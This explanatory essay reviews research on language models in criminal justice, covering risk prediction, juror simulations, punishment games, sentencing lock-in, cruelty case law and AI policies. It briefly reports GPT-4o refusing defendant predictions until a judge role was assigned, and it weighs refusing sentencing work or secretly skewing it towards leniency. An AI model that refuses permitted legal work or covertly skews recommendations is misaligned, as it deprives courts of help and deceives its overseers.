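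Police had rearrested 47.6% of the defendants within two years. The public's majority answers and the COMPAS scores predicted reoffending for about the same share of defendants. All three models predicted it more often, by the widest margin for Hispanic defendants. The models were no more accurate than the public and on average slightly less accurate than COMPAS.

Part of this gap may arise because the question asked about crimes, while the records counted only arrests, so someone answering accurately could say yes more than 47.6% of the time. The members of the public also learned after each answer whether they were right, so they could adjust to the arrest rate, but the models had no such feedback.

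A yes-or-no answer also depends on a hidden probability threshold, which implies a relative weighting of false positives and false negatives that nobody at the court has chosen. Asking for a probability would at least let officials set the threshold.

Small changes to the prompt also changed the answers. Adding COMPAS scores or the public's predictions made the models more accurate and less biased. Adding a photograph changed the predictions regardless of what it showed. An instruction to ignore race and treat discrimination as illegal could make the number of predicted reoffenders fall drastically. These models are from 2024, but the results suggest that a model's rate of yes answers should not be treated as fixed.

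A newer model did better at ranking people by risk. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to estimate the risk of rearrest. GPT-5 had not been trained for the task, but it outperformed a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. The sample is small, and a model can rank people well while overestimating everyone's risk. The study also found that GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions. If GPT-5 wrote that a prisoner was dangerous because he showed no remorse, a parole board could not assume that his lack of remorse had affected the prediction.

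### Verdicts from simulated jurors

The largest recent test concerns guilt instead of risk. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, September 2026) reports how 20 models playing jurors decided 500 invented American criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the defendants' statements and profiles of jurors ranging from very conservative to very liberal, and a practising lawyer checked the cases and statements. The models chose between acquittal and a list of charges, and a human expert had rated the severity of each charge from 0 to 15.

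Each model decided each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. With the statement, average severity rose for 15 of the 20 models and fell for five, but the changes were small, from an increase of 0.59 points for Qwen3 to a decrease of 0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave a harsher verdict 13.7% of the time and a milder one 7.9% of the time.

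A plea for sympathy may lead to a harsher verdict because the statement also contains evidence. In one case, a man has died of a single stab wound during a fight in his partner's apartment. She says that he came at her with a bottle and she reacted. This supports self-defence, but it also makes it harder to doubt that she stabbed him. Wu notes that human jurors sometimes treat remorse as an admission too. Some changes in verdict may also be random, since Wu ran the models with a little randomness where possible.

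The juror's politics had a clearer effect. Across the models, conservative profiles led to the most severe verdicts, followed by neutral and then liberal ones. Jurors also tended to be more lenient towards defendants with a similar background. A lawyer could therefore get a different verdict from the same model by changing the description of the juror. The study provides better evidence about what changes a model's verdicts than about whether models convict more readily than people.

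Sympathy for the victim may also affect models' judgments. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. The models showed a stronger effect than people did, but were less likely to be swayed by a person's prestige. A more admirable victim could make a crime seem worse, but the study does not show that these models would give longer sentences.

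### Punishment in a fairness game

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a game about punishing unfairness. One player divides 30 points with another. An observer who has 10 points can accept the division or give up as many as 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The observer gains nothing by giving up points, so doing so shows a willingness to punish unfairness at their own expense.

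GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all punished more often than the 1,017 people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were 11.7 times the odds for people. If people punished 30% of the time, for instance, o3-mini would punish about 83% of the time. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' rate jumped as soon as the division went from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high, and cost affected it less.

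In a 16–14 division, the divider takes one point more than an equal share and loses all 16 if punished. The game allows no smaller penalty, so a player who wants to express mild disapproval must take away all the divider's points or none. A model also has no use for its own points, which may be why having to give them up affected it less. The result is therefore little guide to how many years in prison a model would recommend. But the models punished slight and serious unfairness about equally often, which is some reason to doubt that they would recommend proportionate sentences.

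Other results suggest the tendency varies between models and prompts. In a similar game in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), GPT models and DeepSeek-V3 often punished unfair divisions, but Qwen-2.5 rarely punished at all. Liu and colleagues found that asking a model to rate its emotions during the game made it punish more. Cost influenced the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, more than the other two models. Like these two, most current models work through a problem before answering, so they might behave more like people in the game.

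### Labels that describe facts and labels that apply a rule

In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested one way training can make a program harsher. They wrote rules, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in an apartment building, and collected pictures and short texts that might break them. Some people answered factual questions about each item, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, without knowing about the rule. Others read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. The factual answers implied more violations than the direct judgments, and programs trained on the factual answers also found more violations.

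People may give the benefit of the doubt when they know their answer will count as an accusation, but they have no reason to when they are only describing a dog. Small mistakes can also add up. Suppose a rule is broken when any one of three features is present, and people report each feature 10% of the time when it is absent. If these mistakes are independent, people will mark about 27% of innocent cases as violations, because 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

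The shoplifting memo by GPT-3.5 resembles this pattern. It listed features of theft, such as concealment and passing the last till, but overlooked the payment that would lead most people to say no theft had occurred. But Balagopalan and colleagues did not test language models or criminal cases, and nobody knows how much of GPT-3.5's training involved such labels. Their finding is most useful to an agency that plans to train its own program. If the program will advise on charges, the people who label its training cases should judge whether a charge is warranted, not just whether certain facts are present.

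Language models can also react to the wording of an accusation more than to its meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared moral ratings by people and GPT-4o mini on a scale from about −4 to 4. People rated cutting off an elder's beard to shame him −2.9, and the model rated it −3.9. After "shame" was changed to "shave", the people's average rose to 0.5, but the model's rating stayed at −3.8. The model can also be more lenient than people. It rated paying off debts before buying food for one's children 3.8, while people rated it −0.3. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024 and may be unusually prone to such errors, but they could matter in criminal justice because police reports are full of words that usually go with guilt.

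### Why opinions and recommendations may differ

Opposing executions is consistent with recommending that a shoplifter be charged, and many people do both. A model would be inconsistent if it described a particular punishment as unjust and then recommended it for a person who fitted the description, with no instruction to follow the law. None of these studies tested for this. They used different models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, and different questions.

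Differences between the tasks are therefore the simplest explanation, and there is good evidence for them. Models are harsher than people on some tasks but not others. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, the models' sentences were closer to the retired judges' average than the individual judges' own sentences were. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, so the result could be mild or severe depending on the precedent. Harshness also does not seem to be a stable trait of a model family. Qwen-2.5 rarely punished in the fairness game, while Qwen3 showed the largest increase in severity among Wu's 20 jurors.

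The role in the prompt explains some of the gap. Wu's juror profiles changed the verdicts, and GPT-4o usually refused to make predictions about defendants whose photographs were included until Mallari and colleagues told it that it was a judge. In the charging experiment, though, when no flaw was present, the prosecutor's role added only 6.6 points with the detailed prompt and 3.3 with the short one. These figures probably understate the effect of the role, because the defence prompts also asked about the prosecutor's decision. Role cannot explain the whole gap, because the models still predicted too many new crimes in the tests without photographs, where Mallari and colleagues assigned no role.

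Pulvino and colleagues give more weight to another explanation, the legal text in the training data. Prosecutors assert in charging documents that the accused committed the crime, officers write police reports from their own point of view, and over 90% of convictions come from guilty pleas. Cases that prosecutors drop produce fewer documents. A model trained on this material could treat prosecution as what normally follows an arrest. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not examine the training data or train a model without such documents. The effect would also depend on which records a model learned from, since training on Indian bail rulings made models more willing to grant bail. Researchers could test whether the legal style itself makes a model harsher by giving it the same facts as a police report and as a letter from a friend.

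After a model has learned from text, developers train it further towards answers that human raters like or that fit written principles. This further training could make the model's general opinions about punishment milder while leaving its recommendations in cases almost unchanged. People often ask chatbots about the death penalty, so developers have a reason to test those answers. They have less reason to check a memo about a shoplifter in Seattle.

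The same training can make a model agree with its user, but that tendency cannot have been strong in the charging experiment, because the defence prompts lowered the scores only modestly. Developers' politics may also matter. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes research which found that models tend to adopt the outlook of the companies and countries that build them. If so, models from different companies should disagree about punishment more often than they did in the informal poll on executions, where all four voted the same way. They could have agreed because of similar training text, similar raters or the strength of the arguments, and a poll cannot separate these causes.

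Researchers could test the explanations against each other by putting one case to one model in several ways. They could describe the man convicted of his third burglary and ask whether 20 years would be fair, what the court will do and what sentence he should get. They could then repeat the questions with the model acting as prosecutor, defence lawyer or judge, and with the facts in plain rather than legal language. If the model called 20 years unjust but recommended it only as a prosecutor, the role would explain the gap. If it still called 20 years unjust but recommended it with no role and no instruction to follow local law, its stated opinion would be a poor guide to the sentences it recommends.

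## Following sentencing norms that may later be judged cruel

A court that uses a language model will probably instruct it to follow the law. The model and the company that built it may still have to judge whether a sentence is just, because many constitutions forbid cruel punishment without listing which punishments are cruel. Judges have had to decide that for themselves, and over the past 20 years they have changed their minds about life without parole more than once.

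### How judges have changed their view of cruelty

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". The modern reading comes from *Trop v. Dulles* (1958). Albert Trop, an American soldier in Morocco, had escaped from a military stockade in 1944 and was gone for less than a day. A court martial convicted him of desertion, and he lost his citizenship as a result. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four of the nine justices, wrote that the amendment takes its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society".

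Warren's phrase includes no method for finding out what the standards are. UNC School of Government's *Graham v. Florida, 560 U.S. 48 (2010)* describes the Court's two approaches. For most prison terms, the Court asks whether the sentence is "grossly disproportionate" to the crime. Gross disproportion is hard to prove, and in 1991 the Court upheld a sentence of life without parole for possessing drugs. For some punishments, it asks instead whether a national consensus has formed against using them on a whole category of people, based on state laws and the sentences state courts give. The Court used the second approach to end the death penalty for people with intellectual disabilities in 2002 and for juveniles in 2005.

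In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), the justices applied the consensus test to a prison term. Terrance Graham was 16 when he took part in an armed burglary at a restaurant. He received probation, and a judge later found that he had broken its terms by joining a home invasion robbery. Florida law allowed a sentence of five years to life for the burglary. The corrections department suggested at most four years, and the prosecutor asked for 30. The judge sentenced Graham to life, with no possibility of parole because Florida had abolished it.

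The opinion as FindLaw reproduces it notes that 37 states, the District of Columbia and the federal government all permitted life without parole for at least some juveniles who had not killed anyone. A count of laws would therefore have favoured Florida, but the majority counted prisoners instead. It found only 129 people serving that sentence nationwide, 77 of them in Florida and the other 52 in ten states and the federal system. (An extract from Oxford University Press gives 123, apparently without six federal prisoners.) For comparison, police had arrested about 380,000 juveniles in 2007 alone for crimes such as assault, robbery, burglary and drug offences. The majority concluded that most of the country had rejected the sentence in practice, even where statutes allowed it.

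The justices also used their own judgement. The majority found that none of the four purposes of punishment justified the sentence, and required states to give these prisoners a meaningful chance of release. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that a sentence may be rare because judges save it for the worst cases. His criticism of the count is fair, since a low number could mean either that judges condemn a sentence or that they seldom need it.

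Two years later, in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the Court ruled against mandatory life without parole for juveniles, although 29 jurisdictions required it for some juveniles convicted of murder. The majority held that a judge must be free to consider the defendant's youth. It gave the number of jurisdictions little weight because many legislatures had never decided that children should get this sentence. They had passed one law sending some juveniles to adult courts and another setting the penalty for adults. *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016) extended the ruling to people sentenced long before, including Henry Montgomery, who had killed a deputy sheriff in 1963 at the age of 17. The Court stopped expanding these protections in *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), where six of the nine justices held that a judge may sentence a juvenile murderer to life without parole without first finding that the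 defendant is beyond reform, as long as the judge was free to choose a lesser sentence.

State courts, which interpret their own constitutions, have gone further. The Juvenile Law Center (2026) reports that Washington's supreme court ended mandatory life without parole in 2021 for people who were 18, 19 or 20 at the time of the crime. Michigan's court did the same for 18-year-olds in 2022, and for 19- and 20-year-olds in April 2025. WEMU's *Michigan Supreme Court strikes down automatic life-without-parole for 19 and 20-year-olds* (2025) reports that roughly 580 prisoners will get new sentencing hearings. Massachusetts's highest court barred life without parole, mandatory or not, for anyone under 21. CommonWealth Beacon's *No life without parole for those under 21, SJC rules* reports that the judges split four to three and that the majority cited brain science and "contemporary standards of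 decency".

Two rulings in 2026 protect older adults as well. Pennsylvania required life without parole for anyone who took part in a felony, such as a robbery, in which somebody died. In March, the state's supreme court ruled that a judge must first consider the person's own role and guilt. Associated Press' *Pennsylvania court upends mandatory use of life-without-parole for second-degree murder* (2026) reports that about 1,000 other prisoners have similar sentences and that the court paused its order for four months so the legislature could respond. In July, Michigan's supreme court struck down the sentence for a group of people convicted under a similar rule before 1980. Michigan Public's *Michigan Supreme Court again limits life without parole* (2026) reports that Edwin Langston, who brought the case, had aided a robbery but was not in the store when the robber shot a customer.

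The European Court of Human Rights held in *Vinter v. United Kingdom* (2013) that a life sentence is inhuman or degrading if the prisoner has no prospect of release and no way to have the sentence reviewed. It also noted wide international support for a first review within 25 years. England kept its whole life orders, and the court accepted them in 2017 because English judges had by then explained that the government must release a prisoner whose detention is no longer justified. England can therefore still lawfully imprison someone until death, as long as the sentence can be reviewed.

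Standards can also become harsher. In 2008 the US Supreme Court found a consensus against executing people for raping a child. Florida authorised that penalty again in 2023, and supporters of the law hope the Court will reconsider. If enough states follow, a count of state laws will support their case. A court that relied only on consensus would have to accept a crueller standard as readily as a milder one.

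### When judges follow a prediction, the count changes

The majority in *Graham* treated sentences as evidence of what judges and juries think is right. A sentence is weaker evidence of that if the judge chose it because a program displayed it. Tools that pull sentences towards the usual one could therefore remove some of the evidence that courts use to decide that a punishment has become cruel. This is an inference from how the Court counted sentences, and nobody seems to have measured whether it happens.

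Suppose judges in one state can sentence a 20-year-old murderer to either life without parole or 30 years. A tool shows them the more common sentence in the records, which at first is life without parole. Over the years more judges come to prefer 30 years, but one in five of those judges follows the tool instead. When half of all judges prefer 30 years, only 40% of new sentences are for 30 years. The tool keeps showing life without parole until 62.5% of judges prefer 30 years, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. If half of the judges who prefer 30 years follow the tool instead, 30-year sentences never exceed half of the records, even when every judge prefers them.

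Once the tool switches, it exaggerates the change. In the one-in-five example, the share of 30-year sentences jumps from 50% to 70%, because some of the remaining supporters of life without parole now also follow the tool. Such a tool might have helped Terrance Graham, whose sentence was already unusual at the time. It would do the most harm to people sentenced early in a change of opinion, when leniency is still the exception.

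Courts would still have statutes, judges' written reasons and the records of places that use no such tool. They could also protect the evidence with little effort by having judges write down their intended sentence before seeing the prediction. A tool that displayed "life without parole 60%, 30 years 40%" would make the disagreement more visible than it is now.

In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) points out that judges change with their society, because they live through events and younger people replace them when they retire. An AI program trained on old cases stays the same until somebody retrains it. She cites a proposal by Eugene Volokh, another law professor, to replace AI judges every three years.

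Crootof thinks a human judge who can overrule the program may not solve the problem, because judges expect to overrule it in exceptional cases. When public opinion turns against a whole class of sentences, the program's unfair outputs are its ordinary ones, so none looks like an exception. She grants that locking a rule into software can also be useful, just as writing a right into a constitution can be. For example, a prison might want a program that cannot schedule more than 15 days of isolation, however frightened its staff become.

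Crootof's description is partly out of date. She wrote about systems that could not cope with new situations, but a court can now paste last week's ruling into a language model's instructions. This helps once an appeal court has ruled, but much less in the years before, when the change in sentencing norms consists of scattered judges giving unusual sentences.

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect people's values to shift too. They contrast "equitable justice", which relies on moral discretion in each case, with "codified justice", which favours standard answers. AI suits codified justice because it is cheap and looks impartial. They predict that its use will lead lawyers and the public to value standardisation more, with some of the largest effects in criminal justice. There are signs of this in how researchers score models. *Evaluating Large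 Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* treats closeness to the average judge as accuracy. By that measure, a judge who gave 20-year-olds a chance of parole ten years before the Massachusetts ruling would count as inaccurate.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of how people and a language model could entrench a shared mistake. In their model, people use their own evidence to estimate an unknown quantity and report their beliefs to an AI, which pools the reports and sends back the result. Each person treats this result as independent evidence, even though it includes their own earlier report. They therefore count their own opinion twice, become more confident, and report that more confident belief in the next round.

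The outcome depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's report, λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI, and N − 1 the number of people. The group converges on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

Above 1, it does not reach the truth, and in simulations it grew steadily more certain of a false answer. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues caution that people usually give each person's view less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other outside information counteract the effect. Outside information may do less to correct beliefs about sentencing. Someone with a wrong belief about rain will eventually see weather that contradicts it, but a judge who wrongly believes that robbers deserve 20 years may never see such evidence.

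They also ran simulations with 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each of which started with an opinion from an internet debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that had only summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. If judges behaved like this, an entrenched norm could end up harsher or milder than the average of their initial views. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, which did much to produce the agreement.

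Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. On the main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward at each of three dates when a newer version replaced an older one. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. A separate check on the most active 1% of users found falls on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

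None of the users were judges doing their jobs, and the topics people raise with a chatbot only imperfectly reflect what they believe. The study is a reason to check for the same loop in courts, where it would be easier to detect because every sentence has a date and a number.

### Experiments on law and justice

Critics would worry less about AI entrenching present sentencing norms if models weighed fairness against the rule, as many judges do. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested whether GPT-4o does this by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Participants decided an appeal in an invented war crimes case. Some read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent regardless,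 as law students had, and no prompt Posner and Saran tried made it behave more like the judges.

In a later experiment, human judges and GPT-5 had to decide which state's law governed a car accident. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes, while GPT-5 applied the rules consistently and made none. Most people want formalism on a technical question like that, but Posner still asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He also argued that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences a judge's decisions.

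The largest study of the question, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people, lawyers and judges in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. The human participants balanced the two. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid.

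These models could set a rule aside when told to, but they did not take the middle course that people took without being told. One line of instructions therefore mattered a great deal, and in a court a software supplier may write that line. There is also some evidence that GPT-4o approved of strictness and did not merely obey an instruction. In related experiments on contracts, described on Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes gave up a legal right when the other side fell into real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally correct as well as legal.

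Newer models seem better at weighing circumstances. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each one, lawyers wrote up the judgment that the court gave, a rigid judgment that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and an ungrounded one that relied on unsupported legal arguments. The study then compared each model's own outcome with all three. On 128 test cases, GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's judgment in 120, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 116, Grok 4.6 in 115 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 108. Of their 53 combined misses, 39 were closest to the rigid judgment. When smaller models with downloadable weights missed, they more often came closest to the ungrounded one.

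The best current models usually reach the same outcome as the court, and when they don't, they tend to follow the statute. The recordings of these cases were public, so the outcomes may have been in some models' training data, even though the researchers had changed the names. Tu and colleagues also supplied comparable precedents. Because the court's judgment counts as the right answer, a model would score lower for rejecting a sentence that later judges called cruel.

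Showing mercy to one defendant is also different from deciding that a whole class of sentences has become unacceptable. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asks models separately whether judges should follow strict rules or consider consequences, and whether they should be bound by precedent or adapt it as society changes. A model could be flexible about rules but rigid about precedent. To reach the Massachusetts ruling, judges had to be flexible about precedent.

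### What a model should do

People disagree about how a model should handle a lawful sentence that may be cruel. Some think it should apply the law and leave reform to legislatures. Others think it should apply the law but point out when a sentence is unusually severe. It could also refuse the work, or recommend the lighter lawful option whenever it is unsure what is just.

The case for simply applying the law is strong. Voters can remove legislators but not the employees of an AI company, and a defendant should not get a different sentence because the court bought different software. The history of slavery gives a reason to doubt it. In *Justice Accused* (1975), the legal historian Robert Cover studied American judges who opposed slavery and still sent escaped slaves back to their owners. Cover found that they tended to say the law left them no choice, sometimes even when they had one.

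In the first case, the law allows only one sentence. Before the 2026 ruling, a man in Pennsylvania acts as lookout in a robbery, and his partner kills someone. A jury convicts the lookout of second-degree murder, and the judge asks a model to draft the order for life without parole. A model that applies the law drafts it, and a model that chooses the lighter option when there is one has to do the same, because the law allows no lighter sentence. The difference between the models would have mattered earlier if a prosecutor had asked which charge to bring, since third-degree murder carries at most 40 years.

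Refusing to draft the order would not help the lookout, because the judge could write it in a few minutes. A model that refused all work on such sentences could hurt him, since his own lawyer might need its help with the appeal. The model could do some good by drafting the order and pointing out that other state courts have ended similar mandatory sentences, so that his lawyer can object in time for an appeal. Sentences like his changed because lawyers kept objecting to them while they were still plainly lawful.

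It is harder to have a model only apply the law when the law allows a wide range of sentences. In Graham's case the law allowed anything from five years to life, so a model instructed to apply it would have to base its recommendation on something else. It would most likely use the usual sentence, which raises Ryberg's dilemma about databases of actual and ideal sentences again.

A model that flags severity could show the judge that a life term for Graham would be one of very few in the country. It needs a benchmark from outside the court to do this well, because 20 years for a third burglary may be ordinary in one state but is close to the longest fixed term for an ordinary murder in Norway. Comparisons over time also help. State Law Research Initiative's *Michigan Supreme Court Bans Mandatory LWOP For People Under 21* cites research by Chris Seeds showing that the routine use of life without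 parole is modern, although it can look like a fixed feature of American law to anyone who reads only recent cases. But judges would soon ignore a model that flagged every long American sentence, so someone has to set the threshold for flagging one.

As with Thomsen's mixture of theories, the best choice under uncertainty depends on how much worse a year too many is than a year too few, and this can favor the lighter option. If a model assigns a 60% probability to a robber deserving 12 years and a 40% probability to his deserving six, it should recommend six once an excess year counts more than one and a half times as much as a missing one. One reason to count excess years more is that nobody can give them back. American federal law also gives some support to the lighter option by requiring a sentence to be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for its purposes.

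An opponent can reply that a lighter sentence may also do permanent harm, for example if the robber stabs someone during the six extra years he would have spent in prison. The evidence that long terms prevent little crime weakens this reply for most offenders, but not for the few who are very dangerous. Supporters of leniency may also overlook its effect on court records. If every court used a model with a built-in tilt towards lighter terms, the records would fill with lenient sentences that no judge had independently chosen, and later courts could no longer read them as evidence of what judges think.

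### Whose values the model would apply

The usual objection to having AI do more than apply current sentencing norms is that developers would be imposing their own values. This is a serious objection to a hidden bias towards leniency, because a few companies supply most of the models that courts are likely to use, and a bias in one of them could shorten thousands of sentences without a vote or a published reason. Refusal at scale raises the same problem. A model that refused to draft life sentences in every court in the country would be closer to a company vetoing a law than to a clerk following a private conscience.

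The objection has less force against a flag that reports facts anyone can check, such as how many people are serving a given sentence, though choosing which facts to report still takes judgement. The objection also covers a model that simply applies the law, wherever the law leaves a choice. A developer whose model defaults to the average sentence has chosen the present norm for everyone who uses it. The developer can honestly answer that the legislature decided if the sentence is mandatory, but not otherwise.

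A model also cannot settle whether a sentence is cruel by reporting what the word "cruel" means. Some judges already consult models about the ordinary meaning of legal terms. Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that applying a legal term is always partly a moral decision, and that meaning gathered from a large body of text has no democratic authority. The moral part may matter little when a judge interprets "landscaping" in an insurance policy, but applying "cruel" is almost entirely a moral decision.

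Of the four courses, an open and factual flag does best on these tests. It helps the lookout somewhat, it works within a range, and it leaves the decision with someone the public can hold responsible. It will not satisfy anyone who thinks the sentence is a grave wrong, and it achieves nothing if the judge does not read it. Courts could go further with less risk of private rule-making if they chose the tilt themselves, for example by publishing a rule that recommendations start in the lower half of the lawful range.

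### Developers' rules and the EU AI Act

AI companies have written relevant documents, though none covers sentencing in detail. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect the rule of law and legitimate authority, but also hopes that the mistakes of Claude's own time and place will not limit its ethics. In its behaviour, Claude should keep a strong default towards conventional conduct and express disagreement by arguing openly or declining to take part, never by deception or sabotage. Claude could therefore flag a concern about a sentencing recommendation or refuse to help with it, but could not secretly skew it towards a shorter term.

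The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely less on the model's own ethics. They require models to comply with applicable law and, on contested moral questions, to present the significant views fairly without pursuing an agenda. If asked whether a life sentence is cruel, a model that followed them closely would probably set out both sides.

The companies' rules for customers are more specific. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits using Claude to decide on sentencing or parole. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as law and law enforcement without human review. It also prohibits using only personal traits or profiling to predict that someone will commit a crime. Under either policy, a judge can apparently still ask for legal research or a draft. The rules therefore depend on the same distinction between advice and decision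 that disappears when a busy court adopts whatever the program suggests.

The European Union's AI Act has a wider scope. It classes systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, unless they do only minor preparatory work. It also covers tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. The Act counts bodies that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement authorities, so it covers prisons that score inmates for this risk. Since February 2025, the Act has banned predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

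Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine training data for bias, test accuracy and design for human oversight, which includes making users aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. Public bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. A tool that predicts sentences could meet most of these duties and still reproduce very long sentences, because accuracy tests compare its predictions with the courts' decisions and bias tests compare its results for different groups.

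The duties have not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those in courts and prisons, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a European prisoner with a complaint about an AI tool used by a court or prison has to rely mainly on older law, such as the EU's 2016 directive on police and criminal justice data, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the right to a review under *Vinter*.
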